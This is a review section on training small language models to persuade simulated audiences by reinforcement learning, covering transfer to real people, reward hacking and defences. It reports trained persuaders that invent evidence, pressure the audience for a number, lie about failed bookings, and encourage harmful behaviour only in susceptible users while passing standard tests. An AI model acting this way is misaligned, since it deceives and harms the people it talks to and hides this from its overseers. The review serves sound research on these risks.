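In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion weights, on about 2,700 examples. The audience was Llama-3.1-8B, which chose one of seven positions on a claim. The reward was how far the audience moved up this scale. They then tested the persuader on 475 claims with two audience models from other developers. The table gives the average shift after three rounds of conversation for the first of the two RL methods they tried.

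| Audience | Before training | After training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

Training made the persuader more convincing to every audience, so it had not learned only the quirks of one Llama model. But it stayed well behind DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model from early 2025 with no special training in persuasion. Training closed 16% of the gap when Llama was the audience and 70% when Mistral was. The choice of audience also mattered more than the choice of persuader, since the three-billion-weight model, before this training, moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

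Training on one audience can also make a persuader worse with another. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained two small persuaders against Qwen2.5-7B, first with plain RL and then with an added aid based on theory of mind (working out what someone else thinks). With the aid, the persuader lists likely objections to its claim, and a small classifier estimates how strongly the audience holds each one. The persuader receives the objections and estimates in its instructions before it writes.

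Language models sometimes agree with a claim and also with its opposite, so the software asks the audience about both and combines the answers into an agreement score, *S*, between 0 and 1. A message that raises the score to *S′* earns

reward = (S′ − S) / (1 − S)

Going from 0.25 to 0.50 earns 0.33, while going from 0.75 to 0.875 earns 0.50. A small gain with a nearly convinced audience can therefore earn more than a large gain with a hostile one. The table shows the average shift in agreement on a 100-point scale across three sets of topics.

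| Persuader | Training | Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Plain RL | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | RL with the aid | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Plain RL | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RL with the aid | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Plain RL made the Qwen persuader less effective on Phi-4, a Microsoft model, than it was before training. The Llama persuader, trained with the same reward and practice audience, gained more than nine points on Phi-4. No one could have predicted this difference from the results with the training audience. With the aid, the Qwen persuader did about as well on Phi-4 as it had before training, but it did slightly worse on Llama-3.1-8B than with plain RL, perhaps because the classifier had learned to predict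 only Qwen2.5-7B's attitudes.

The gain from plain RL also depended on conversation length. The persuaders trained on three-turn conversations. When Han, Liu and You extended the test to ten turns, the Qwen persuader with plain RL stopped improving after the third turn and finished only about 1.2 points ahead of the untrained model. With the aid, it kept improving and finished almost 12 points ahead.

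The two studies reached opposite results about which persuader is better. Both tested DeepSeek-R1 and a trained Llama-3.2-3B on an audience simulated by Llama-3.1-8B, with overlapping sets of topics. In Cheng and You's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 moved the audience more than three times as far as the trained model did. In Han, Liu and You's, the model trained with plain RL moved the audience 17.7 points and DeepSeek-R1 moved it 8.3. Better training of the Llama model may explain some of the reversal. But DeepSeek-R1 had no such training in either study, and its effect fell from about 21% of the scale in Cheng and You's experiment to 8% in Han, Liu and You's. The instructions given to a simulated audience, and the way researchers score it, can evidently change a persuader's measured skill by more than a factor of two.

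### Sales calls and charity appeals

*Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes small Qwen models trained to recruit merchants into a paid promotion and couriers into a bonus scheme. Most of the researchers work at Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. Each simulated person had three to six hidden concerns, drawn from a bank of 89 for merchants and 78 for couriers. Records of more than 100,000 real calls guided how the simulated people spoke and reacted. A simulated person's willingness to accept could rise substantially only when the persuader resolved a concern.

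The reward was +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and changes in willingness adjusted the credit for each message. At each point, the software also compared what the persuader would write with and without access to the hidden concerns, and trained the uninformed version to write more like the informed one.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the merchants, this raised the larger persuader's acceptance rate from 26.2% to 48.5%, compared with 30.5% for ordinary outcome-based RL. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 50.8% as the persuader. The gains appeared with all six simulators Zhang and colleagues tried and averaged 13.8 points. The test merchants were new, but their concerns came from the same bank of 89. A persuader could therefore do well by learning the list, which would be useful mainly to a company that has a good one.

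The charity experiment gives the weakest evidence of improvement. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained a small network to choose among 27 strategies, such as an appeal to logic or praise for the donor. The software usually took a suitable line from a collection of 1,017 real conversations about giving to Save the Children. A Mistral model played the donor, and the network based its choices partly on an estimate of the donor's personality, updated at every turn.

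Three predictors supplied the reward, which rose with predicted agreement and predicted donation and fell with a predicted change of mind. In tests on real conversations, they explained 1.5% of the variation in agreement, 15.5% in donations and 6.3% in changes of mind. Versions that used the personality estimate generally earned more reward across 240 test conversations. But the same predictors scored those conversations, and the same model simulated the donor, so the result shows that the network learned to get higher scores from three rather poor predictors.

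The simulated donor also had problems. In a sample conversation that Zeng and colleagues print, it slips into the fundraiser's role. When the fundraiser asks how much it would like to give, the donor asks whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you today", and the software labels this question as an offer to donate.

### What the persuaders learned to do

Liu and colleagues' persuader learned to start with questions and make proposals later. About 80% of its opening messages asked an open question about the character's worries. Concrete plans and requests for commitment were most common in the middle of the conversation. In one scenario, a laboratory manager wants a senior scientist to replicate a result before publishing it. The scientist hates being pressured. After two exchanges with almost no effect, the persuader offered a 30-day plan with "no forms, no committees", and that one message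 earned 72% of the belief reward for the whole conversation. The persuader then left the decision to the scientist, who accepted. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the same character's belief score to its maximum by the sixth exchange but never got a decision.

The persuader's instructions include the advice to "diagnose first", and the judge who scores the transcript gives credit for doing so. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the role of RL when they say that this pattern emerged from it without explicit instruction about phases of conversation. The untrained model had the same instructions and also asked most of its questions early. Training mainly taught the model to follow those questions with specific plans and a request for a decision.

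Han, Liu and You had GPT-4o label their persuader's tactics. After training with the aid, the persuader more often looked for common ground, made concessions and answered objections before the audience raised them, and it relied less on rhetoric and appeals to what other people think. Zhang and colleagues' persuader learned to probe for hidden concerns. When they removed the rewards based on changes in willingness, the persuader became pushier and less attentive to the other person's reactions, and acceptance fell.

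Three groups, using different rewards, all ended up with persuaders that look for the objection and answer it. This approach may work in general, but two of the groups also designed their simulated audiences to respond to it. Liu and colleagues tell each character to state its concerns explicitly and to keep each one open until the persuader resolves it. Zhang and colleagues make acceptance depend on the number of concerns resolved. Real people don't always explain their objections, like the parent in Chen's data who just wrote "busy". A persuader trained only on audiences that explain theirs gets no practice with such people.

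The three-sentence limit in Liu and colleagues' experiment makes it a better test of skill than most, because the persuader can't win just by saying more, as the AI may have done against coached debaters in the 2026 trials.

### From unseen simulators to people

A persuader that succeeds with a simulator it was not trained on has learned something more general than one model's quirks. How much more general depends on how different the new simulator is, and in these experiments it was not very different. When Liu and colleagues replaced Qwen3-14B with GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 4.5, they gave the new model the same profile, instructions and checklist. Zhang and colleagues' simulators also shared personas and rules. Both experiments therefore changed the underlying model more than the audience it simulated.

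Even so, the models played the characters differently. Characters who saw the proposal as a threat to their identity fully accepted it 65% of the time when played by Qwen3-14B, 80% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 30% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The groups are small, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the choice of model matters about as much as the psychology written into the character. If so, at least two of the three models misrepresent how such people behave, and the experiment doesn't show which.

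Agreement between simulators isn't much better evidence, because they can all err in the same direction. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent handled customer-service tasks for real people and for several kinds of simulated customer. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time with simulators based on three leading models, so the simulators agreed closely but were all about 20 points too high. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulators are too cooperative. Wang and colleagues warn that RL can exploit a simulator's tendency to agree with mistakes.

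The most direct test of whether training on simulated users carries over to real people used ordinary assistants rather than persuaders. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant by RL, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a chatbot told to act as a user. The other was the same chatbot after further training on real users' messages, which taught it to write like them. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

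The assistant that practised with the role-playing chatbot earned steadily higher rewards during training, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant that practised with the simulator built from human messages won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained version. Using a larger role-playing model didn't help. In automated tests based on real users' requests, the gap between the two assistants was widest for open-ended work such as creative writing and close to zero for mathematics and coding. Persuasion has no single correct answer, so it probably belongs with the open-ended tasks.

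Testing the assistants with an unseen simulator would have revealed the problem if that simulator was based on human messages. The assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when Suh and colleagues paired them with the simulator built from human messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with role-playing ones. In a larger study, Phan and colleagues similarly found that agents trained with a simulator based on human conversations beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unseen simulators. However, they evaluated those agents with simulators, not people.

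None of the five persuasion experiments tested its persuader on an audience model trained to reproduce human replies. Their unseen audiences were all general-purpose chatbots, and the role-play-trained assistant could have passed that kind of test while being no better for people. Suh and colleagues measured which assistant people preferred, not whether anyone changed their mind, so their result doesn't prove that persuasion training would fail in the same way. It does show that training can produce a large improvement with a role-playing simulator and no improvement with people.

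The researchers asked people to check some of the conversations. Experts who read 100 of Han, Liu and You's transcripts correctly inferred the simulated person's final attitude 78% of the time. In Cheng and You's study, 45 participants read transcripts and generally judged the audience's changes of position reasonable. For Zhang and colleagues' simulator, annotators could find a grounded reason for 94.8% of decisions. These checks show that the simulated people behave coherently, but they don't test whether the persuaders could get real people to change their beliefs or part with money.

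### How quickly a persuader can learn

The experiments are much better evidence about speed. Liu and colleagues' persuader went from 5.0% to 52.5% acceptance after only about 3,840 conversations. Han, Liu and You's training took 200 steps of about 400 seconds each, or roughly 22 hours on five workstation graphics cards. A small company or a determined student could afford either training run.

That speed applies to small models with a lot to learn. None of these studies trained a model as capable as the ones that beat champion debaters. Such a model already asks for decisions and answers objections, so it might gain much less from training. It might also learn faster, because it would more often try a good approach that training could reinforce. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't settle this, because it shows only that a small model can catch up with a larger one on a task the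 larger one never practised.

The persuaders quickly learned how to win over simulated people. If the simulator responded as real people do, they might learn something useful about people from the same few thousand conversations. Building that simulator would take far more human data than any of these five groups collected, and would probably cost far more than the training itself.

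## How persuaders exploit flaws in a simulated audience

Reward hacking means raising a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured. A persuader trained on a simulated audience can do this in three ways, which have very different results when it is used on real people.

Some tricks work only on the simulator. If a simulated voter agrees with any message containing the words "as experts now accept", the persuader will learn to put that phrase in every message, and real voters will ignore it. Other tricks work on both simulators and people. A persuader that falsely tells every customer the price goes up at midnight may close more sales in both settings. A persuader can also change the audience's answer but not the audience's beliefs. If the reward is the number a simulated juror reports, a message ending "please say 100 so we can finish" might raise the number without changing the juror's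 view of the case.

Tricks that work only on the simulator waste training and leave the persuader weaker than its scores suggested, but they are harmless when the real audience is human. They could do harm if the real audience is a language model, and El and Zou (2025) point out in *Moloch's Bargain* that shoppers may come to rely on AI agents to buy things for them. Tricks that change only the audience's answer can still get a person to sign or pay without being convinced. False urgency and similar tactics are the most serious because they exploit weaknesses that people share with the simulator, so a persuader that hacks its reward this way gets better at persuading people.

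A simulation alone can't show whether a trick that works on the simulated audience would also work on people. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Pro argued with people about policy, finance or health, and a judge model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while maligning other groups and making people doubt their environment were associated with more change in belief. These are correlations, and the AI may have turned to fear mainly with people who were already resisting. But if they reflect real effects, a simulator that responds to both frightening messages and manufactured doubt would teach the persuader one tactic that fails on people and one that works.

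When Akbulut and colleagues told the AI to use manipulative cues, the share of its replies that contained one rose from 8.8% to 30.3%, but people's beliefs and behaviour often changed no more than without that instruction. Training could change this, because it would reinforce the cues that persuade.

### Tricks that work only on the simulator

The clearest case comes from customer service. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an AI agent learned by RL to handle bookings and orders for a simulated customer. One version of the customer ran at a temperature of 0.1, at which a language model nearly always picks its most likely next words, and another ran at 1.0, which lets the wording vary. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner, but its performance then fell on a standard test of such tasks, while the performance of the agent trained with the varied customer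 did not.

*LOGIGEN* attributes the gap to phrasing that gets extra hints or friendlier answers from one particular model. The reward was sound because it came from checking a database at the end of the task. In persuasion training, the reward usually comes from the simulator too, so such phrasing could also raise the score directly.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares language models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with records of whether it did. Every model's judgments agreed only slightly with the records. The models gave too much weight to staying close to the topic and signalling credibility, and too little to novelty and emotion. A persuader trained on these judgments would probably learn to exploit the errors by repeating the other person's vocabulary and citing many credentials, while offering fewer ideas the person hadn't heard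 before.

Asking the models to judge as outside observers made them harder to persuade, but how much harder depended on the strategy. That would change which tricks work best, but it wouldn't eliminate them.

### Invented evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trains small Qwen models to prosecute the Old Bailey trials that Cheng and colleagues had used. The prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence and sends three messages. After each message, a larger Qwen model playing a juror reports a probability of conviction. The reward is the total rise in that probability plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Any evidence that isn't on the list is invented, so fabrication is much easier to count than in an open debate.

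Before training, the four-billion-parameter prosecutor raised a juror who started at 10% by 49 points. After 100 updates, it raised the juror by 86 points, out of a possible 90. Over the same training, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. One trial concerned Francis Smith, who killed a man during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804. The claims that Wei and colleagues tested as fabrications included one that no one had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

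After training, the models also made more things up when persuading a buyer to view a house or a patient to eat better, though they had not trained on either task. The number of fabrications by the eight-billion-parameter model more than doubled.

Honest tactics also worked on the juror. Across 8,800 conversations, logical appeals were associated with higher final probabilities of conviction, as were misrepresentation and false information. All of these tactics increased the reward, so training could favor whichever was easiest to find.

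Some of the fabrication wasn't deliberate, because the prosecutor models were also losing track of the evidence. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether each was true. Models with more training accepted more of the claims, and they made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked the question on its own.

Invented evidence probably works on people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found language models very effective at changing people's answers to scientific reasoning questions, even when arguing for false ones. When people could find out the right answer afterwards, a poor record made the AI less persuasive, though they still trusted it more than its record deserved. Fabrication therefore works best when nobody checks the claims. The simulated juror heard only the prosecutor, whereas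 a real jury would also hear from a defence lawyer who could challenge invented evidence.

The prosecutors also became more likely to write lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Wei and colleagues class this as coercion, but it also looks like an attempt to change the reported number directly, since few lawyers would use that phrase with a juror. It is hard to tell whether the simulator's belief changed too, because we can check a language model's beliefs only through its other answers and later choices.

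Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by hiding their questions from the persuader, so it can't easily tailor messages to them. They describe the score as the simulated person's internal belief state, but it is still one model's answer to a question. In their experiment, the score rose without leading to full acceptance.

When the audience is human, researchers can compare stated views with actions. In Akbulut and colleagues' health experiments, an AI instructed to manipulate people changed their stated preference between two supplements, but had no detectable effect on whether they gave up part of a bonus to try one or asked to see an adviser. Perhaps people were only being agreeable, or perhaps they changed their minds, but not enough to give up money for a supplement.

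### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou's experiment covers more commercial tasks. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, speeches for real congressional candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, who compared two messages at a time, commented on each and chose one. The models were then trained on the messages that won the majority vote, a simpler method than RL. In a second version, called text feedback, they also learned to predict the characters' comments.

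GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems. The table shows the results of text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version, minus 50%.

| Problem | Model | Gain (points) | Messages with the problem before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: invented figures | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
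| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 3.0 | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: invented figures | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rows got worse, which is hard to put down to chance alone, but most of the changes are small. The most striking result is the jump in Qwen's invented figures on social media, which El and Zou describe as 188.6% more disinformation. In one case, Qwen raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. They also highlight a 14% rise in deceptive selling, which is a change from 2.3% to 2.6% of Llama's pitches. The untrained model's results varied by more than that across three runs of the same check (1.8% to 2.5%). Their summary also pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in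 disinformation, although Llama's own figures look much the same.

The results depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the training with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and location instead of a short biography. The trained models still won more often, and on average misrepresentation still rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. The rate of invented figures in election speeches didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. So some of these behaviors may be responses to one simulated audience.

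Only sales pitches were tested on people, not the speeches or posts. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training on text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy, but they didn't spend any money. They chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, almost exactly the same as the simulated shoppers' 55.9%. El and Zou's significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

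This is evidence that a gain from simulation can carry over to people, but we can learn little from it about deception. If 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, only one or two of the 49 would have. People must have preferred the trained pitches mostly for other reasons, such as style.

Deception doesn't always increase with training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put models in situations where a business goal conflicted with honesty. When the reward favoured the business, fifty RL updates (half as many as Wei and colleagues used) raised the rate of deception by only two points, which could be chance. In a separate test, training on examples graded for deception seemed to make the model's lies more successful but not more frequent, a change that counting lies would miss.

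### Picking out susceptible users

A persuader can use different tricks on different people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In each round, the users rated the model's replies, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings.

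In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if they heard about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk people out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

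Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, while the rest gave good ratings to sound advice. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged only them, giving everyone else proper advice. The reward favours this targeting because treating the susceptible users badly loses no approval, whereas treating everyone badly would lose the approval of the other 98%. The result held even when the background details didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

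Targeting makes the behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained on users of whom 2% were susceptible. Averaging the persuasive effect across users would also hide the behaviour. The chatbot's written reasoning helped little, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

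The researchers simulated all of these users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a model will find and exploit a susceptible minority if there is one, but it doesn't measure how many real people would respond like this. Williams and colleagues argue that a small number is enough to cause the problem, which is reasonable given the 2% result. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 suggests that the problem also occurs outside simulations.

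### What the defences achieve

The bluntest defence is to penalise the model for drifting away from its starting version, but this discourages unusually good arguments as well as tricks. El and Zou cite a study by Kaczér and colleagues in which such penalties reduced harmful behaviour but also made the model perform worse. That study wasn't about persuasion, but there is no obvious reason the trade-off wouldn't apply there too.

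Developers can also combine several reward models, so that a trick has to fool all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), whom Wei and colleagues cite, found that this mitigates reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. The reason is that averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share. If we measure errors as multiples of the variance in messages' true effects, the correlation between the average score of *k* simulators and the truth is

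r = 1 / √(1 + shared + own/k)

Averaging five simulators that each have a correlation of 0.3 raises the correlation to 0.58 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.38 if half of the error is shared. With half of the error shared, no number of simulators could raise it above 0.41. Phan and colleagues warn that simulators from different model families may share biases.

Using several judges can't fix a bad simulator. Suh and colleagues trained assistants on the average score of two judge models, and the one that practised with a role-playing chatbot still did no better with people. Another option is a coarser reward. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system whose reward models output only 0 or 1, so the model being trained gains nothing by making a good reply look slightly better, but it still earns the full reward for any trick that turns a 0 into a 1.

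The evidence is better for varying the audience and for using human data. Suh and colleagues trained versions of the same small assistant with four simulators, then tested them on 1,024 real requests and with another simulator that had not been used in training. Other AI models judged the results.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant on real requests (%) | Score with an unseen simulator built from human messages (0–100) |
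|---|---|---|
| Role-playing chatbot | 55.4 | 73.0 |
| The same, with real opening messages | 59.9 | 74.7 |
| The same, with varied personalities | 61.3 | 76.8 |
| Trained on human messages | 68.4 | 82.8 |

The untrained assistant scored 61.1 with the unseen simulator. Varied personalities helped, but human data helped more, and a larger simulator trained on human messages raised the win rate to 75.0%. But a more capable chatbot doesn't necessarily play the role of a person more realistically. *OdysSim* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the least realistic simulated customers it tested, apparently because developers had trained them heavily to be helpful.

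Suh and colleagues also suggest retraining the simulator repeatedly as the assistant changes, but they didn't test this. Williams and colleagues' experiment shows a limit to this approach. Their chatbot got new ratings of its latest replies in every round, as if the simulator were always up to date, and its behaviour still got worse. The fault was in how the users responded, and fresh ratings only reflected that fault more accurately.

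### Why a better defence can produce a better persuader

Varied audiences, human data and retraining all work by making the simulated audience more like a real one. Tricks that work only on the simulator then stop raising the reward, and training reinforces whatever persuades real people. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 12 drafts, a correlation of 0.3 gained 1.0 percentage points. Averaging five independent simulators would raise the correlation to 0.58 and the gain to 1.9 points, so making the reward harder to hack would also nearly double the extra persuasive effect.

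Some of the persuader's improvement would come from better arguments and some from exploiting human weaknesses. If false urgency works on people, it also works on an accurate simulator, and the persuader is rewarded for using it.

Making a simulated audience more sceptical can encourage the persuader to lie, although it is the natural correction for a known flaw, that simulators agree too easily. When Wei and colleagues trained a prosecutor on jurors who started at 50%, it invented evidence in 73% of trials by the end of training. With jurors who started at 10%, it did so in nearly all trials. The more sceptical jurors were harder to convince without being more realistic, and the prosecutor had more to gain from lying to them.

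Stopping a persuader from exploiting human weaknesses requires changing which behaviour is rewarded. Wei and colleagues found that explaining which tactics were off limits, or first training the model on honest examples, reduced manipulation at the start, but the effect faded as RL went on. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it. Training models to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it but barely changed their use of manipulative tactics.

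Penalizing manipulation directly worked better. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each manipulative tactic that a judge model found cut the number of these tactics by more than half in both prosecutors. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion, such as invented or twisted evidence. The same Qwen model played the juror, judged the tactics for the penalty and measured the improvement, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to write fabrications that it fails to detect.

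Williams and colleagues saw a similar result when they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that training models to be truthful can reward subtler deception.

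The penalty also made the prosecutors much less persuasive. With it, training increased their effect on the juror by 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% in the earlier runs without it, which used a plainer prompt and half as many updates. Starting from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini raised the gains to 31% and 49%, with even less manipulation. A company that wants only sales or votes would still have strong reason to pay for a more realistic simulator but little reason to add the penalty, since, as El and Zou note, the harm from deception usually falls on the public.

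## Persuaders optimised on a model of people and then tested on people

A few research groups have built a model of how people respond, used it to improve a persuader or something like one, and then measured the improvement on real people. The largest of these experiments improved the persuader by selection alone. The experiments that used RL are much smaller, and most study choices or approval rather than opinions.

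### Choosing the most persuasive reply

In the second and third of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to an ordinary persuasive chatbot and others to the same chatbot with their reward model picking the best of its draft replies at each turn. The difference between the groups therefore measures what the reward model added.

The reward model increased the persuasive effect of two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, by 2.3 percentage points from a baseline of 7.3, or about a third of a point per reply over an average conversation of seven turns. This made the smaller model, which can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

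Commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gained much less from the reward model. It made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.8 points in the third. The combined estimate is a gain of about 0.6 points on a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' own training makes these models write nearly the same reply every time, and the selection formula predicts little gain when the drafts hardly differ.

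Commercial models may still have room to improve, despite the small gain from selection. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size and differ only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage. That is more than five times what the reward model added to commercial models. Selection was also limited because all the drafts at a given turn followed the same instruction. The reward model could pick the best of 12 stories, for example, but it couldn't switch from a story to a list of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think their result understates what a reward model can do.

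Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. This instruction increased persuasiveness as much as the reward model did, and it needed no human data.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this added only 0.3 points, a difference that could be chance. One likely reason is that many of those conversations succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, so a model that imitates them learns whatever the AI happened to say to such people. The reward model learned from both failed and successful conversations, so it had a better chance of identifying what distinguished them.

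None of this was RL, because the scores never changed the persuader's weights. Dalmiere and colleagues describe their scorer as a model trained by RL, while Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs to predict an outcome using ordinary fine-tuning. RL against the same reward model might help commercial models more than selection did, because it isn't limited to the drafts they usually write, but it would also increase the risk of overoptimisation.

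The test of transfer was also easy. The reward model learned from British adults on Prolific, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested it on British adults from the same site, who discussed mostly the same political issues. Some were probably the same people, since the count of 76,977 participants includes only 42,357 individuals. The gain could well be smaller on a new issue or in another country.

### What the reward model selected for

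Using the reward model to choose replies added 1.15 fact-checkable claims per conversation for the Llama models and 0.32 for the commercial models in the third experiment, though the second increase falls just short of statistical significance. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

At that rate, the extra claims account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points the Llama models gained and about 0.1 of the 0.8 points the commercial models gained. Even at the top of the uncertainty range for the effect of a claim, they account for less than a fifth of either gain. The calculation assumes that a claim has the same effect within one instruction as between instructions, which may not be true. If it is roughly right, most of the improvement came from something other than the number of claims, perhaps better-chosen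 claims or a closer fit to what the person had just said. The 2026 trials left open whether AI has any advantage besides speed and length, and this is a hint that there is some skill to learn.

The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models, while imitation raised it by 4.9 points. The share was 12.5 points lower for OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o than for the older version.

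False claims may be a by-product of trying to persuade people rather than the reason they are persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. But the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether false claims persuade people.

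The researchers also tried giving the persuader or the reward model personal information, including the participant's starting opinion, the reasons for it, and details such as age, education and party. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.4 points on average. Simulators are poor at predicting which people will respond to which argument, but a persuader trained on them seems to lose little by treating everyone as an average person. However, participants told the chatbot about themselves as they talked, so even the version without a profile could adapt to them.

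To estimate the combined effect of all these methods, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, based on the language model, instruction, training and personalisation used in each. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, it was 26.1. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in each of the selected conversations, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% overall. The reward model accounts for only part of the 15.9 points, and the choice of language model and instruction probably contributed more.

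In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The reward model didn't exist yet, so the experiment couldn't test whether the points that model later added would last.

### Learning from fixed pairs of arguments

Dalmiere and colleagues found the opposite about imitation. In their study, 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The AI texts took account of the reader's background and values. The first trained model was a small Llama model that had learned from conspiracy websites. The researchers trained it to imitate the arguments in Anthropic's collection, then used preference optimisation on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments from the same collection.

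| Source of the texts | People | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy websites | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same, then trained to imitate arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same, then given preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Imitation produced a gain of 0.30 standard deviations (*d* = 0.30). Preference optimisation added 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

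The gain from imitation is easy to reconcile with the British result, because the models in the British experiments could already argue well. A model that has learned from conspiracy websites isn't very good at writing a case for statehood, so showing it thousands of words of ordinary argument would help.

The failure of preference optimisation is harder to interpret. With about 175 people in each group, a 95% interval for the added effect runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, so the study could have missed an improvement most of the size of the gain from imitation. Dalmiere and colleagues say their result doesn't establish that the two models are equally persuasive.

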